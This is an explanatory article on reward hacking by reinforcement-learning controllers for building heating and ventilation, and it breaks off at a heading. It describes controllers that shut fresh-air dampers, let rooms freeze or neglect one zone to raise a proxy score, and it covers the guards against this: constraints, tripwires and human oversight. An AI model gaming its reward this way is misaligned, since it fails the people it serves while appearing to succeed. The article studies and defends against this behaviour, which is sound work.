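# Reward hacking in learned controllers for buildings and other physical plants, and the guards against it

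## How a learned controller runs a building, and what reward hacking means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that later scores rise. Engineers use it to build controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), where the program sets water temperatures, air flows or heater power, and the score usually combines energy use with some measure of comfort. Reward hacking occurs when the controller earns a high score through behaviour that the formula's designers did not want, because the formula omits something they care about or gives it the wrong weight. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them solutions that meet a task's stated requirements but not its intent.

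The reason to use a learned controller despite the risk is to save energy. Cooling indoor space takes about a tenth of the world's electricity, according to a 2018 estimate cited in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). Their team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, let a learned controller run the chiller plants (the machinery that makes cold water for air conditioning) of a university campus and a mixed commercial building. In three-month trials, it used about 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites than Trane's conventional controller. Most published work has not reached a real building. Only 11% of studies had done so in an earlier survey by Wang and Hong, cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026).

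### The layers of building control

The lowest level is the equipment. Boilers heat water and chillers cool it, pumps and fans move water and air, and valves and dampers control how much flows through. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use a four-storey teaching building in British Columbia as their reference. It has about 20,000 square metres of floor and ten air-handling units. One of these units mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, filters it, passes it over coils of hot or cold water and sends it to seven zones. A damper box at each zone controls how much air the zone gets.

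The low-level loops sit one layer above the equipment. Each loop compares a measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and moves one device to close the gap. The simplest is an on/off thermostat, which switches the heat on below one temperature and off above another, so the room temperature swings by at least 1.1 °C. Most HVAC loops instead use proportional–integral (PI) control, which opens a valve in proportion to the present error and adds a term for the error accumulated so far. This usually keeps the variation below 1.1 °C. PID control adds a third term for the error's rate of change, but engineers leave that term switched off in most buildings.

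In one test facility that the review describes, the heating setpoint is 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and 15.6 °C overnight, while the supply air stays at 12.8 °C all year. A chiller plant normally follows a fixed set of rules, called the sequence of operations, which picks the setpoints and decides which machines run. The rules run on the building management system, the software and hardware that read a building's sensors and control its equipment.

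A learned policy, the trained rule that turns sensor readings into control actions, can attach to this stack at several points. It can tune an existing loop by adjusting the loop's gains, which requires only permission to change a few parameters. It can replace the loop and send commands straight to valves and fans. The reward must then provide all the information that the loop's error signal did. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues observe that such replacement is rarely total, since a lower layer usually still corrects commands that would violate an equipment limit. The policy can also choose setpoints and leave every loop below unchanged. The review adds a hybrid, in which learning works alongside model predictive control, an optimiser that plans ahead with a model of the building. Luo and colleagues' controller chose setpoints and also switched machines on and off. The building management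 system checked each recommendation for safety and could alter it before it reached the equipment.

The harm a bad reward can do depends on where the learned controller attaches. A badly tuned gain makes one room oscillate, which somebody notices, but a badly chosen setpoint can put a whole plant in the wrong condition for weeks while every loop beneath it works correctly.

### State, action, reward and return in one heated room

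A single equation describes a heated room well enough for most of what follows:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

T is the indoor temperature and T_out is the outdoor temperature. R is the thermal resistance between them, and heat escapes more slowly when R is higher. C is the room's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. Q is the heat going in from the heating system and from sunshine, people and machines. The left-hand side is the rate at which the room stores heat.

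An invented room has R = 5 °C per kilowatt and C = 4 kilowatt-hours per °C. It is 0 °C outside, and the heater is the only source of heat. At 21 °C the room loses 21/5 = 4.2 kW, so a heater running at 4.2 kW holds it steady. With the heater off, the room cools by about a quarter of a degree in the first fifteen minutes and reaches 14 °C after eight hours.

Now let a policy run the heater. Every fifteen minutes it receives the state, the list of numbers available for the decision: indoor and outdoor temperature, the hour, perhaps a forecast. It returns an action, here the heater power for the next quarter of an hour. The reward is the score for that interval. A common form is

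reward = −(energy used) − w × (discomfort)

with energy in kilowatt-hours and discomfort in degree-hours outside a comfort band, say 20 to 26 °C. The weight w sets how many kilowatt-hours one degree-hour of discomfort is worth. Training does not maximise the single reward. It maximises the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted by a factor slightly below one.

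Reward and return can favour different policies. Suppose people arrive at 7 am, when the room is at 18 °C. One policy heats at 10 kW until the room reaches 20 °C and then holds it there, while another leaves the heater off. With w = 4, heating scores −4.3 in the first quarter of an hour and doing nothing scores −2.1, because heating uses energy immediately but the room takes time to warm up. Over four hours, without discounting, the heating policy uses 23.7 kWh and accumulates 1.3 degree-hours of discomfort, for a return of −28.9. The idle policy uses no energy but accumulates 14.7 degree-hours, for a lower return of −59.0. With w = 1, the returns are −25.0 for heating and −14.7 for idling, so the policy that leaves people cold has the higher return.

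A real plant has the same structure with more variables. Luo and colleagues' controller took 50 sensor values as its state and chose a twelve-dimensional action every five minutes. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. They handled comfort through separate limits on the sensor readings.

### The proxy and what it stands for

The reward formula is a proxy for the true objective, which is what the owner and occupants want from the plant, including things that no sensor measures. *SINERGYM* (2024), a simulation testbed for building control, uses a weighted sum of power consumption and degrees outside a comfort range as its default reward. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) applies the same idea to eight zones with a comfort range of 20 to 26 °C. Its reward ignores humidity and air speed, although both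 affect how warm a person feels, because the testbed has no sensors for them. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), the comfort term is zero whenever the building is unoccupied, whatever the temperature. This avoids heating an empty office, but it also means the term doesn't penalize freezing temperatures when the building is empty at night.

Each of these is a reasonable engineering choice, but each leaves something out. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality and lack of daylight each scored 9 out of 10 as influences on comfort, and uncomfortable temperature scored 8. That is a small sample, but temperature is the only one of the three that nearly every HVAC reward includes.

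Suppose that 30% of the heat loss in the invented room comes from warming about 50 litres of fresh air a second, and that the policy also controls the outdoor-air damper. With the damper shut, holding 21 °C takes 2.9 kW instead of 4.2 kW. The discomfort term stays at zero because the temperature hasn't changed, and the proxy return goes up. The air goes stale, but the formula has no term for air quality. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true objective.

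Adding a term for carbon dioxide would close this gap, but others would remain. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but could hardly list all the constraints in advance. Much of the true objective exists only as the judgement of people who know the building.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

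J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Going from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Heating and idling are such a pair in the heated room if the proxy has w = 1 and the owner's true weight is 4. Switching from heating to idling then raises the proxy return by 10.3 and lowers the true return by 30.1.

The paper's main result is that unhackable pairs of rewards hardly exist. It considers all stationary policies, meaning those whose choice depends only on the current state and may involve chance. Over this set, a pair is unhackable in only two cases. Either one reward is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or the two rewards are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. The abstract mentions only the trivial case, and summaries often do the same.

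The reason is geometric. A policy's return is the sum, over every state-action pair, of the reward times the discounted number of visits, so it is linear in the visit counts. Each policy can be treated as a point in the space of visit counts, and each reward has one direction in that space along which its return increases fastest. Unless two rewards share the same direction, some small step increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. If the policy set has room on all sides of a point, it contains a policy at the end of that step. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still have that room.

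The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, states that are all reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current transition. Because temperatures are continuous, the proof strictly applies only to a version of a building with the readings rounded to steps. If the list of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, so an engineer's own formula may not be safe.

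This is less worrying for someone building a controller than the theorem first suggests. By this definition, any mismatch in w that changes the order of two policies makes a pair of reward functions hackable, however small the loss. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair does not necessarily lead to hacking. They point to experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

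Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the earlier condition too restrictive and propose one that compares policies with a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. A formula counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that arise under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. This definition excludes formulas unrelated to the goal and policies that are merely mediocre. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the base policy imitated human drivers. Speed was a good proxy under that policy only because human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp. The optimised cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. True reward fell from about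 −2,300 to about −57,000.

For a building, the natural base policy is the controller already installed. Under an ordinary schedule that runs the ventilation whenever people are in, energy and temperature may track the owner's wishes quite well. The correlation fails once a policy starts shutting dampers that the schedule always left open. The definition is weak because it depends on the old controller. If the plant was badly run, a policy can neglect fresh air and still do better overall, which would not count as hacking under the definition. (Trane's rules had already been tuned before the 9% and 13% trials, so they were a harder baseline to beat.) Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition and train against the worst proxy with a given correlation, since a designer seldom knows how the formula is wrong.

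### Failures that look like reward hacking

Complaints about cold or stuffy rooms can come from reward hacking or from three other causes. An engineer can tell most of these causes apart by comparing the proxy reward in training with the same formula computed from the building's own readings.

| Cause | Proxy reward in training | Proxy reward in the building | What the owner finds |
|---|---|---|---|
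| Too little training | Low | Low | Poor control, often erratic |
| Deliberate trade-off | High | High | The compromise the owner chose |
| Wrong simulator | High | Low | Poor control that nobody predicted |
| Reward hacking | High | High | Something of value lost |

An under-trained policy scores poorly on its own reward formula. Further training helps, but it tends to make things worse when a policy is hacking its reward. Training takes a lot of data. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained each controller for a simulated heat-pump house on 1.2 million fifteen-minute steps, or 34 years of operation. A real plant sampled every five minutes yields about 300 steps a day.

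The same experiments show what a deliberate trade-off looks like. Liebeskind and colleagues trained controllers at twelve comfort weights between 0.02 and 2 and found that each weight corresponds to a point on a curve of energy against discomfort. Energy use depended on the weight mainly between about 0.05 and 0.4. Beyond that, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew by about two orders of magnitude. An owner who has seen such a curve and picks a low weight gets a cool house and has no grounds for complaint. It is unclear how often anyone looks at the curve, and Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights set by trial. Where nobody chose the compromise, a trade-off is hard to tell from a hack because the reward is high in both cases, so somebody has to ask the owner.

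Errors in a simulator show up sooner. If the invented room's true resistance is 4 instead of 5, a policy that learned to send 4.2 kW on a freezing day leaves the room at 16.8 °C, and the measured reward drops with the temperature. The two problems can overlap, because training can also find and exploit a simulator's errors. Dharna and colleagues therefore distinguish gaming the training signal from breaking the intended limits of the training environment. A policy that draws free heat from a software bug does the second, and it loses its high score in the real building. A controller can also look poor in simulation and do well in the building. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in which a learned controller used 29% more energy in simulation than an idealised predictive controller. In the actual building, it improved temperature control by 68%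 over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The two comparisons have different baselines, so the first figure did not predict the second.

### The guards

If almost every imperfect proxy can be hacked, protection must come from something other than the reward formula. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the set of policies or limit the optimisation. In a building, three kinds of guard do this.

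Physical constraints limit what the controller may command and what state the plant may reach, regardless of the reward. In an air-handler controller described by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the reward scores only temperature, and a separate rule overrides any action that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. Such a constraint rules out one bad outcome, but the proxy can still be hacked, because the remaining commands form a smaller control problem to which the same theorem generally applies. A requirement can also be taken out of the reward and imposed as a constraint during training, but Laidlaw and colleagues note that this shifts the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

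Tripwires are monitored conditions that a well-behaved controller should never meet. If the controller meets one, the system raises an alarm or switches the plant to a conventional fallback controller. Human oversight gives operators the information and authority to step in when something goes wrong in the building that nobody thought to specify in advance.

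## Writing the reward and finding its loopholes

A reward formula is easiest to fix before training, when an engineer can work out by hand what any behaviour would score. Most reward formulas for buildings use the same two terms, energy and discomfort, so they tend to have the same flaws.

### The usual formula and its units

Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, used the default SINERGYM reward, which in full is

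reward = −ω λ_P P − (1 − ω) λ_C D

P is the HVAC power in watts, and D is the number of degrees outside the comfort range. The constants λ_P and λ_C bring watts and degrees to a similar size, and ω, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much energy counts relative to comfort. Dividing the reward by ωλ_P gives −P − wD, the same form as in the heated room, with w = (1 − ω)λ_C/(ωλ_P). Dividing by a positive constant does not change which policy scores best, so choosing the three constants amounts to choosing w, the number of watts that count as much as one degree outside the comfort range.

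A designer who adjusts only ω may never see how much power the reward trades for a given gain in comfort. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) states that a 1% improvement in comfort is worth 300 W, a figure that a client could dispute. Manjavacas and colleagues chose their scaling constants by trial and warn that this may make the reward slightly inaccurate.

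Errors in writing the reward formula can change a penalty by orders of magnitude, or even reverse the intended preference. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024) multiplies a data centre's power by 10⁻⁵, so that a load of about 100,000 W incurs a penalty of about one point, roughly the size of the comfort term. If somebody later logs power in kilowatts and keeps the factor, the energy penalty shrinks a thousandfold without an error message. In Manjavacas and colleagues' formula, ω weights power, but in their description of a later experiment, ω = 1 means a controller trained on comfort alone. Anyone who used the formula with the later values would train a controller with the opposite preference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices*, print a safety term with a reversed inequality, so that it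 gives an infinite penalty at any temperature above 60 °F (15.6 °C). They enforced the limits separately in their code, so the error probably did no harm.

### How low a comfort weight switches the heating off

In the same invented room, R is 5 °C per kilowatt and the outside temperature is 0 °C, so holding the room at 20 °C, the bottom of the comfort band, takes 20/5 = 4.0 kW. The reward subtracts 1 for each kilowatt-hour used and w for each degree below 20 in each hour. Holding the temperature then scores −4.0 an hour. If the heating stays off, the room eventually falls to 0 °C and the score is −20w an hour. Holding the temperature scores higher only if 20w is more than 4.0, so w must exceed 0.2, which is 1/R.

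Switching off scores −5.0 at w = 0.25, where the best policy heats, and −3.0 at w = 0.15, where the best policy lets the room freeze. No intermediate temperature is ever best, because a room held at a steady temperature T below 20 scores −T/R − w(20 − T), which is a straight line in T, so the highest score is always at one end. An owner who lowers w a little to get a slightly cooler building and a smaller bill may therefore see no change until w is low enough that the controller stops heating.

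This threshold depends on the insulation but not on the outdoor temperature, which cancels out because the heat loss and the shortfall are both proportional to the gap between it and 20 °C. In a leakier building with R = 3, holding 20 °C takes 6.7 kW and the threshold rises to 0.33, so a policy trained with the weight of 0.25 that kept the first building warm would leave the heating off. With a heat pump, the threshold also depends on the outdoor temperature, because the pump delivers less heat per unit of electricity when it is cold outside. If it delivers four units of heat per unit of electricity on a mild day and two on a freezing one, the threshold in the R = 5 room is 0.05 on the mild day and 0.10 on the freezing one. A policy trained with w = 0.08 would then heat the room on the mild day but not on the freezing one.

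In the earlier four-hour comparison, idling scored higher than heating even at w = 1, five times the threshold. That comparison counted the energy used to warm the room but ended before most of the stored heat had been of any use, which raised the break-even weight to about 1.8. Discounting also raises the threshold, though by less. Each extra degree stores 4 kWh in the room. The reward penalizes that energy use immediately, but the saving comes later, when the policy lets the room cool, and is discounted. The threshold becomes 1/R + ρC, where ρ is the discount rate per hour. With a discount factor of 0.99 per quarter of an hour, ρ is about 0.04 and the threshold is 0.36, so w = 0.25 is too low to favor heating even in the well-insulated room. With a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold is 0.22. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential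 Buildings* lists its discount factor among the tuned training settings, next to the learning rate, but in a slow building the discount factor is effectively part of the reward because it changes this threshold.

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, varied the weight in a more realistic setting. They trained controllers for one bedroom of a Swiss apartment, using a model they had fitted to more than three years of its data. Their base formula gave 1 kW of power the same penalty as half a degree outside the comfort limits, which is w = 2 in the units above. They then multiplied and divided the energy weight by powers of two and compared each controller with a plan computed with perfect knowledge of the future.

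From w = 1 to w = 32, the controllers came close to the ideal plan, usually with similar energy use and slightly more discomfort. At w = 0.5, the controller used very little energy and kept the room only slightly more comfortable than a simple thermostat rule would. At w = 0.25, training quickly produced a policy that "never uses energy at all".

This result fits the threshold arithmetic, but the study does not prove that idling was the best policy under that reward, because training may have got stuck. The ideal plans that Di Natale and colleagues plot stop at w = 0.5, and their learned controllers had already drifted away from the ideal at the low-energy end, which suggests that training was at least part of the problem. They also ran the sweep with only one random seed, and in a separate test, one of ten controllers trained with identical weights settled on a noticeably different compromise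 from the rest. The bedroom is cold whether the reward or the training is at fault, so the distinction matters little to an engineer. Di Natale and colleagues advise erring towards comfort, since too high an energy weight did more damage than too low a one.

In the same experiments, however, the controllers usually heated or cooled slightly more than they needed to when the comfort limits tightened. Di Natale and colleagues had added random noise to the thermometer readings during training, so a reading could fall outside the comfort band and incur the penalty even when the room was within it. Staying well inside the limits made this less likely. The occupants lose nothing by this, but the owner pays for the extra energy.

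Whether noise has this effect depends on the weight w. Raising the temperature by one degree always uses 1/R more energy, but it lowers the penalty by w only when the reading is below the limit. If the room is steady and the errors are independent, the best-scoring temperature therefore puts a fraction 1/(Rw) of readings below the limit. In the R = 5 room with w = 2, that fraction is 10%. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the best policy holds the room about 0.4 °C above the limit. With w = 0.25, the fraction of readings that show a violation rises to 80%, and the best policy holds the room about 0.25 °C below the limit.

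### When some discomfort pays

Manjavacas and colleagues found that policies settled near and beyond the temperature limit. They trained three standard algorithms on a simulated office and a simulated data centre in three climates, with equal weights on energy and comfort. In the office, no learned controller scored higher than the rule-based one. In the data centre, one of the algorithms, TD3, scored higher than the rule-based controller in every climate. It did so by using much less power while letting the temperature leave the permitted 18 to 27 °C range more often, a violation they call "ultimately profitable for the agent".

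The size of the deviations matters more here than their number. In the hot climate, TD3 let the indoor temperature exceed 27 °C by less than 0.7 °C and never let it fall below 18 °C. In the office, the SAC algorithm let the temperature go about 1.6 °C above the comfort range and 2.4 °C below it, but much of that was poor control, because the controller was slow to adjust when the range jumped from 20–23.5 °C to 23–26 °C in June.

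The data-centre result looks like a trade-off that the reward formula encourages. A linear penalty is very small for the first tenth of a degree over the limit, so a policy that saves power by drifting just past 27 °C is acting in line with the weights. It becomes a hack if the owner regards 27 °C as a real limit, which the formula cannot express. The policy would look reckless if judged by time outside the range and harmless if judged by average temperature, so an engineer needs to know both how often it exceeds the limit and by how much.

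Raising the comfort weight improved comfort only up to a point. Manjavacas and colleagues trained their best algorithm for each building with comfort at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the total weight, and the largest improvement came between 25 and 50%. In two combinations of building and climate, 100% gave slightly more discomfort than 75%. Testing 95, 97 and 99% barely changed the results, and the researchers concluded that the controller had reached the equipment's physical limits.

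### Scoring crude behaviours by hand

The quickest way to find what a reward formula leaves out is to score a few crude behaviours (everything off, every device at one end of its range, every device held at its current setting) and compare them with the behaviour the owner wants. If a crude behaviour scores higher, training will probably find it.

To score the earlier damper example this way, suppose the invented room is a 250 m³ meeting room with ten people in it, and the damper admits 100 litres of fresh air a second. This time the room's 4.0 kW heat loss excludes the heat needed to warm the fresh air. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so warming this stream from 0 to 20 °C takes an additional 0.1 × 1.2 × 20, or 2.4 kW. Closing the damper saves all 2.4 kW without incurring a temperature penalty.

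Each person breathes out about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second. Ten people therefore add 180 litres an hour to the room's 250,000 litres of air, which raises the concentration by 720 parts per million (ppm) an hour when no fresh air comes in. With the damper open, the concentration settles at roughly 920 ppm, about 500 ppm above the outdoor level. After the damper closes, the concentration passes 1,000 ppm within seven minutes and reaches nearly 2,400 ppm after two hours.

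The table gives long-run scores per hour, ignoring the heat that the people give off.

| Behaviour | Power (kW) | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 | What the people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 °C, damper open | 6.4 | −6.4 | −6.4 | Warm room, fresh air |
| Hold 20 °C, damper shut | 4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | Warm room, stale air |
| Heating off, damper shut | 0 | −5.0 | −10.0 | Freezing room, stale air |

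At w = 0.25, the behaviour the owner wants scores lowest, below switching everything off. Fresh air acts like an extra heat leak, which raises the threshold for heating from w = 0.2 to w = 0.32. Doubling w to 0.5 gives the freezing room the lowest score, but the stale room still scores highest at that weight and at every higher one.

A penalty for carbon dioxide, the obvious fix, also has to exceed a threshold to work. Suppose the reward formula subtracts v for each ppm above 1,000. Supplying more fresh air uses energy in proportion to the flow, but each extra litre dilutes the carbon dioxide by less than the one before. The policy that maximizes the reward keeps the room at 1,000 ppm only if v is at least 0.0036 kWh per ppm-hour. At half that value, it supplies 61 litres a second and the room stays at about 1,240 ppm. This threshold does depend on the weather, doubling at an outdoor temperature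 of −20 °C. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by not letting their controller adjust the ventilation dampers, because they judged that tampering with them could endanger people. If a controller has to use the damper, a fixed minimum for outdoor air, enforced outside the reward, also avoids the problem.

The same check works for any other device. An engineer can move the device to each end of its range and see which term of the reward formula gets worse. If none does, the result is either a saving with no drawback or a loophole, and only someone who knows the plant can tell which.

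### Paying for low consumption

Some designers want to reward the controller for using less energy than a target as well as penalize it for using more. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) considered this in *From Data to Valves* for a controller that opens and closes the chilled-water valves of air-conditioning units in hotels. Their energy term is −α(E − T) when energy use E is above the target T, and +β(T − E) when it is below. They set β to zero because otherwise the controller would earn reward for keeping a valve closed while the rooms overheated.

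This happens easily with their weights, which are 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy, because the comfort term can never fall below −1. Suppose, for illustration, that energy is measured in multiples of the target and that β is 1. A closed valve then earns 0.6 for using no energy and loses at most 0.4 for discomfort, so it scores at least +0.2 however uncomfortable the room is. A valve that keeps the room comfortable on exactly the target energy scores zero. With β at zero, the closed valve scores −0.4, which is worse than the comfortable valve's score.

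Even without the bonus, a policy can sometimes score higher by sacrificing comfort to save energy. With α = 1.5, one of the values that Ali and colleagues used, meeting the full demand on a hot day that needs 1.5 times the energy target incurs an energy penalty of 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. The penalty for the worst possible discomfort is only 0.4, so on this invented scale the best policy stops at the target and lets the room get hot.

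The cap on the comfort penalty causes the problem. In Ali and colleagues' formula, the penalty reaches its maximum when a room is 2 °C from its setpoint, so a room 6 °C away receives the same penalty. They report that in one simulated training run, the rooms spent between 11 and 51% of the time more than 2 °C from their setpoints. In that range, a slightly better action did not improve the score, so the score could not guide the learning algorithm back towards comfort.

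Ali and colleagues label their claims by the kind of evidence behind them, and they mark the reward design as proposed and simulated, not measured. The simulation was also weak. Their first-generation controller learned in a simulator that predicted each unit's next state by looking up the seven most similar moments in the building's log. In such a log, valves are open when rooms are hot because the old controller opened them in response to the heat. On some units, the simulator therefore predicted that opening a valve would heat the room. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions in the simulator, although they rose together in the raw data. A reward that penalizes energy use then gives a policy a higher score for opening valves. The team added physical rules to correct the energy predictions but eventually retired the whole generation.

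They give five reasons. The cause-and-effect relationships in the simulator were fragile and varied from unit to unit. Policies trained from scratch reached conditions that the log did not cover, and every remedy that worked kept them within recorded conditions, where a simulator is unnecessary. The simulator could not evaluate the outcomes that matter. Each site needed separate training, and the software took 112 seconds to start. Finally, a frozen policy could not adapt to its building. The second generation has no simulator and learns each night from the building's recorded data.

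In the best-looking result, comfort violations fell from 57.4% to 42.3% with about 10% less energy, but this was for one unit in the first-generation simulator. Both generations have run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs the controller's advice and never sends it to a valve. Nobody could assess energy use during the live shadow trial because a broken meter left the readings blank. The argument for setting β to zero rests on algebra that anyone can check, but nobody knows yet whether the finished reward gives good control in a hotel.

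### Gaps in the comfort term

The shape of the comfort penalty determines how a policy behaves outside the comfort band. The vehicle-cabin study subtracts one point whenever the temperature the occupant feels is outside 24 ± 1 °C, whether it is 26 °C or 40 °C. With a yes/no penalty like this, a policy that can't quite reach the band, or would lose more reward than it gained by reaching it, gets no reward for staying close. Wang and colleagues used the square of the deviation instead. Their controller reached a given reward level after 5 rounds of training, while one trained with a yes/no penalty took 20 and was still fluctuating after 40.

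A squared penalty has a smaller fault, because the first fraction of a degree of deviation adds almost nothing to it. In the R = 5 room, with a weight of 0.25 per squared degree, the best policy holds the temperature at 19.6 °C indefinitely. Most owners would prefer that to a heating system that suddenly switches off.

The target inside the comfort term can also be wrong. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues contrast fixed targets of 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer with an adaptive model, in which the neutral temperature is 0.31 times the average outdoor temperature plus 17.8. When the outdoor average is 25 °C, the neutral temperature is 25.6 °C. If the adaptive model describes the occupants better, a reward built around 24 °C encourages cooling they do not want, and a policy that holds that target perfectly will waste energy.

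Wang and colleagues score comfort only from 8 am to 5 pm. They keep the office between 60 and 90 °F (15.6 and 32.2 °C) at other times so that it doesn't freeze at night, but they still don't score the comfort of someone who stays until seven. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the comfort penalty to zero whenever the sensors detect nobody in a simulated seven-zone office. The simulation takes its occupancy from office records, so a cold room cannot make people leave. In a real office it could, and the empty room would then incur no comfort penalty. A controller trained on past records would not learn to exploit this, but one that kept learning in the building might.

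Yang and colleagues' comfort index has another gap. It assumes a gentle air speed of 0.15 m/s, even though their controller changes the fan speeds. The reward therefore penalises a fan at full speed for the electricity it uses but not for the draught it creates. Calculating the reward with each device at its limits would reveal this.

A reward based on a single temperature sensor ignores most of the building. In Manjavacas and colleagues' five-zone office, the controller receives one zone temperature and chooses one pair of setpoints for the whole building, and the reward uses one indoor temperature. Wang and colleagues point out that in an open-plan office, areas near the vents get more heating and cooling, while areas near the windows get more sun. A policy that keeps a thermometer beside a vent at the right temperature may therefore leave the desks by the windows several degrees too warm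 or too cold.

With more sensors, the designer has to combine their readings, and sums and averages hide extremes. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* adds up the degrees outside the band over eight zones, so eight zones each half a degree too warm get the same penalty as one zone four degrees too warm. Its SAC controller used 27.6% less energy than the rule-based one, and the share of time with any zone outside the band fell from 46.6% to 37.8%. But one small zone, with eight people in 16 m², accumulated 10,713 degree-hours of violation over the year, while the median zone had 4,513. Since that zone was outside the band for at most 37.8% of the year, its violations averaged more than 3 °C.

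The paper attributes this to the crowding, which makes the temperature rise faster than the controller anticipates. A second controller, trained on the same formula with a different algorithm, had a median of only 615 degree-hours, so the sum does not make this outcome inevitable, but it does keep the penalty for neglecting one zone small. Squaring each zone's deviation before adding would make the penalty for the single bad zone eight times the combined penalty for the eight mild ones.

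Averages can mislead in the published results as well. Wang and colleagues report temperature violations of less than 1%, averaged over six zones and all working hours. If the violations all fell in one zone, its occupants would be uncomfortable for up to 6% of their working time, or about 15 days a year. Yang and colleagues weight each zone by the number of people in it, so someone working alone has little effect on the average. If eleven people are in a zone where the index predicts 6% dissatisfaction and one is in a zone where it predicts 80%, the average for the building is about 12%. Several of the controllers they tested had averages near 12%, which could mean that everybody was slightly uncomfortable or that one person was very uncomfortable.

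### Wear on the equipment

Valves, dampers and fans wear out faster when a controller changes their settings often, and a reward based only on energy and comfort doesn't penalize those changes. In Wang and colleagues' simulated office, the existing schedule produced 9,776 control changes, while a learned controller that saved 37% of the energy produced 36,057.

Wang and colleagues added a penalty for every switch between on and off. With more weight on that penalty, a controller switched units only 6,010 times and saved slightly more energy (39%), while temperature violations rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. That trade-off would suit most buildings. But a unit that is permanently off never switches, and as they raised the penalty further, the controller tended to "simply turn off VAV units", the boxes that supply air to each zone. Energy use fell again and discomfort rose.

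The extra term also changed the effect of the other weights. When Wang and colleagues raised the weights on energy and temperature both from 1 to 10, energy savings fell from 41% to 36% and violations fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. In a formula with only those two terms, raising both weights equally would not have changed the best policy. It probably did here because the penalties for switching and humidity stayed the same and so counted for less. After adding a term, an engineer has to score the crude behaviours again.

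Yang and colleagues tested a penalty on changes in fan speed with ten controllers in the same simulated office. With the penalty, their own method fluctuated 69% less, with almost no change in energy use or comfort. The other nine also became steadier, but all used more energy, including one planning controller that used 9% more, and eight gave less comfort. The penalty formula was the same for all ten, so nobody could have predicted these side effects from the formula alone.

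## Testing whether a trained controller exploits its reward

Scoring crude behaviours by hand finds only the loopholes that an engineer can think of. Training searches many more behaviours, so the finished policy needs its own test in simulation before it controls any equipment. The engineer first records quantities that the reward leaves out and plots them against the proxy reward during training. The engineer then compares the policy with a trusted controller, replays anything suspicious in a second simulator, and finally reviews the worst hours of the simulated year.

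### Measures that stay out of the reward

The record should cover things the owner cares about but the reward formula leaves out, such as carbon dioxide in each room, the temperature at the desk farthest from the sensor, the flow of outdoor air and the number of times each valve moves. This step is easier before installation, because a simulator can report quantities that the real building has no sensors to measure.

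These measures have to stay out of the reward. If carbon dioxide is penalized, the policy will trade it against energy use, and a good reading no longer shows that the policy also behaves well where nothing penalizes it. Repeated retraining causes the same problem more slowly. An engineer who keeps changing the weights until every recorded measure looks acceptable is choosing policies by those measures. The engineer can avoid this by leaving one or two of them unread until the last check.

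### Proxy and outcome through training

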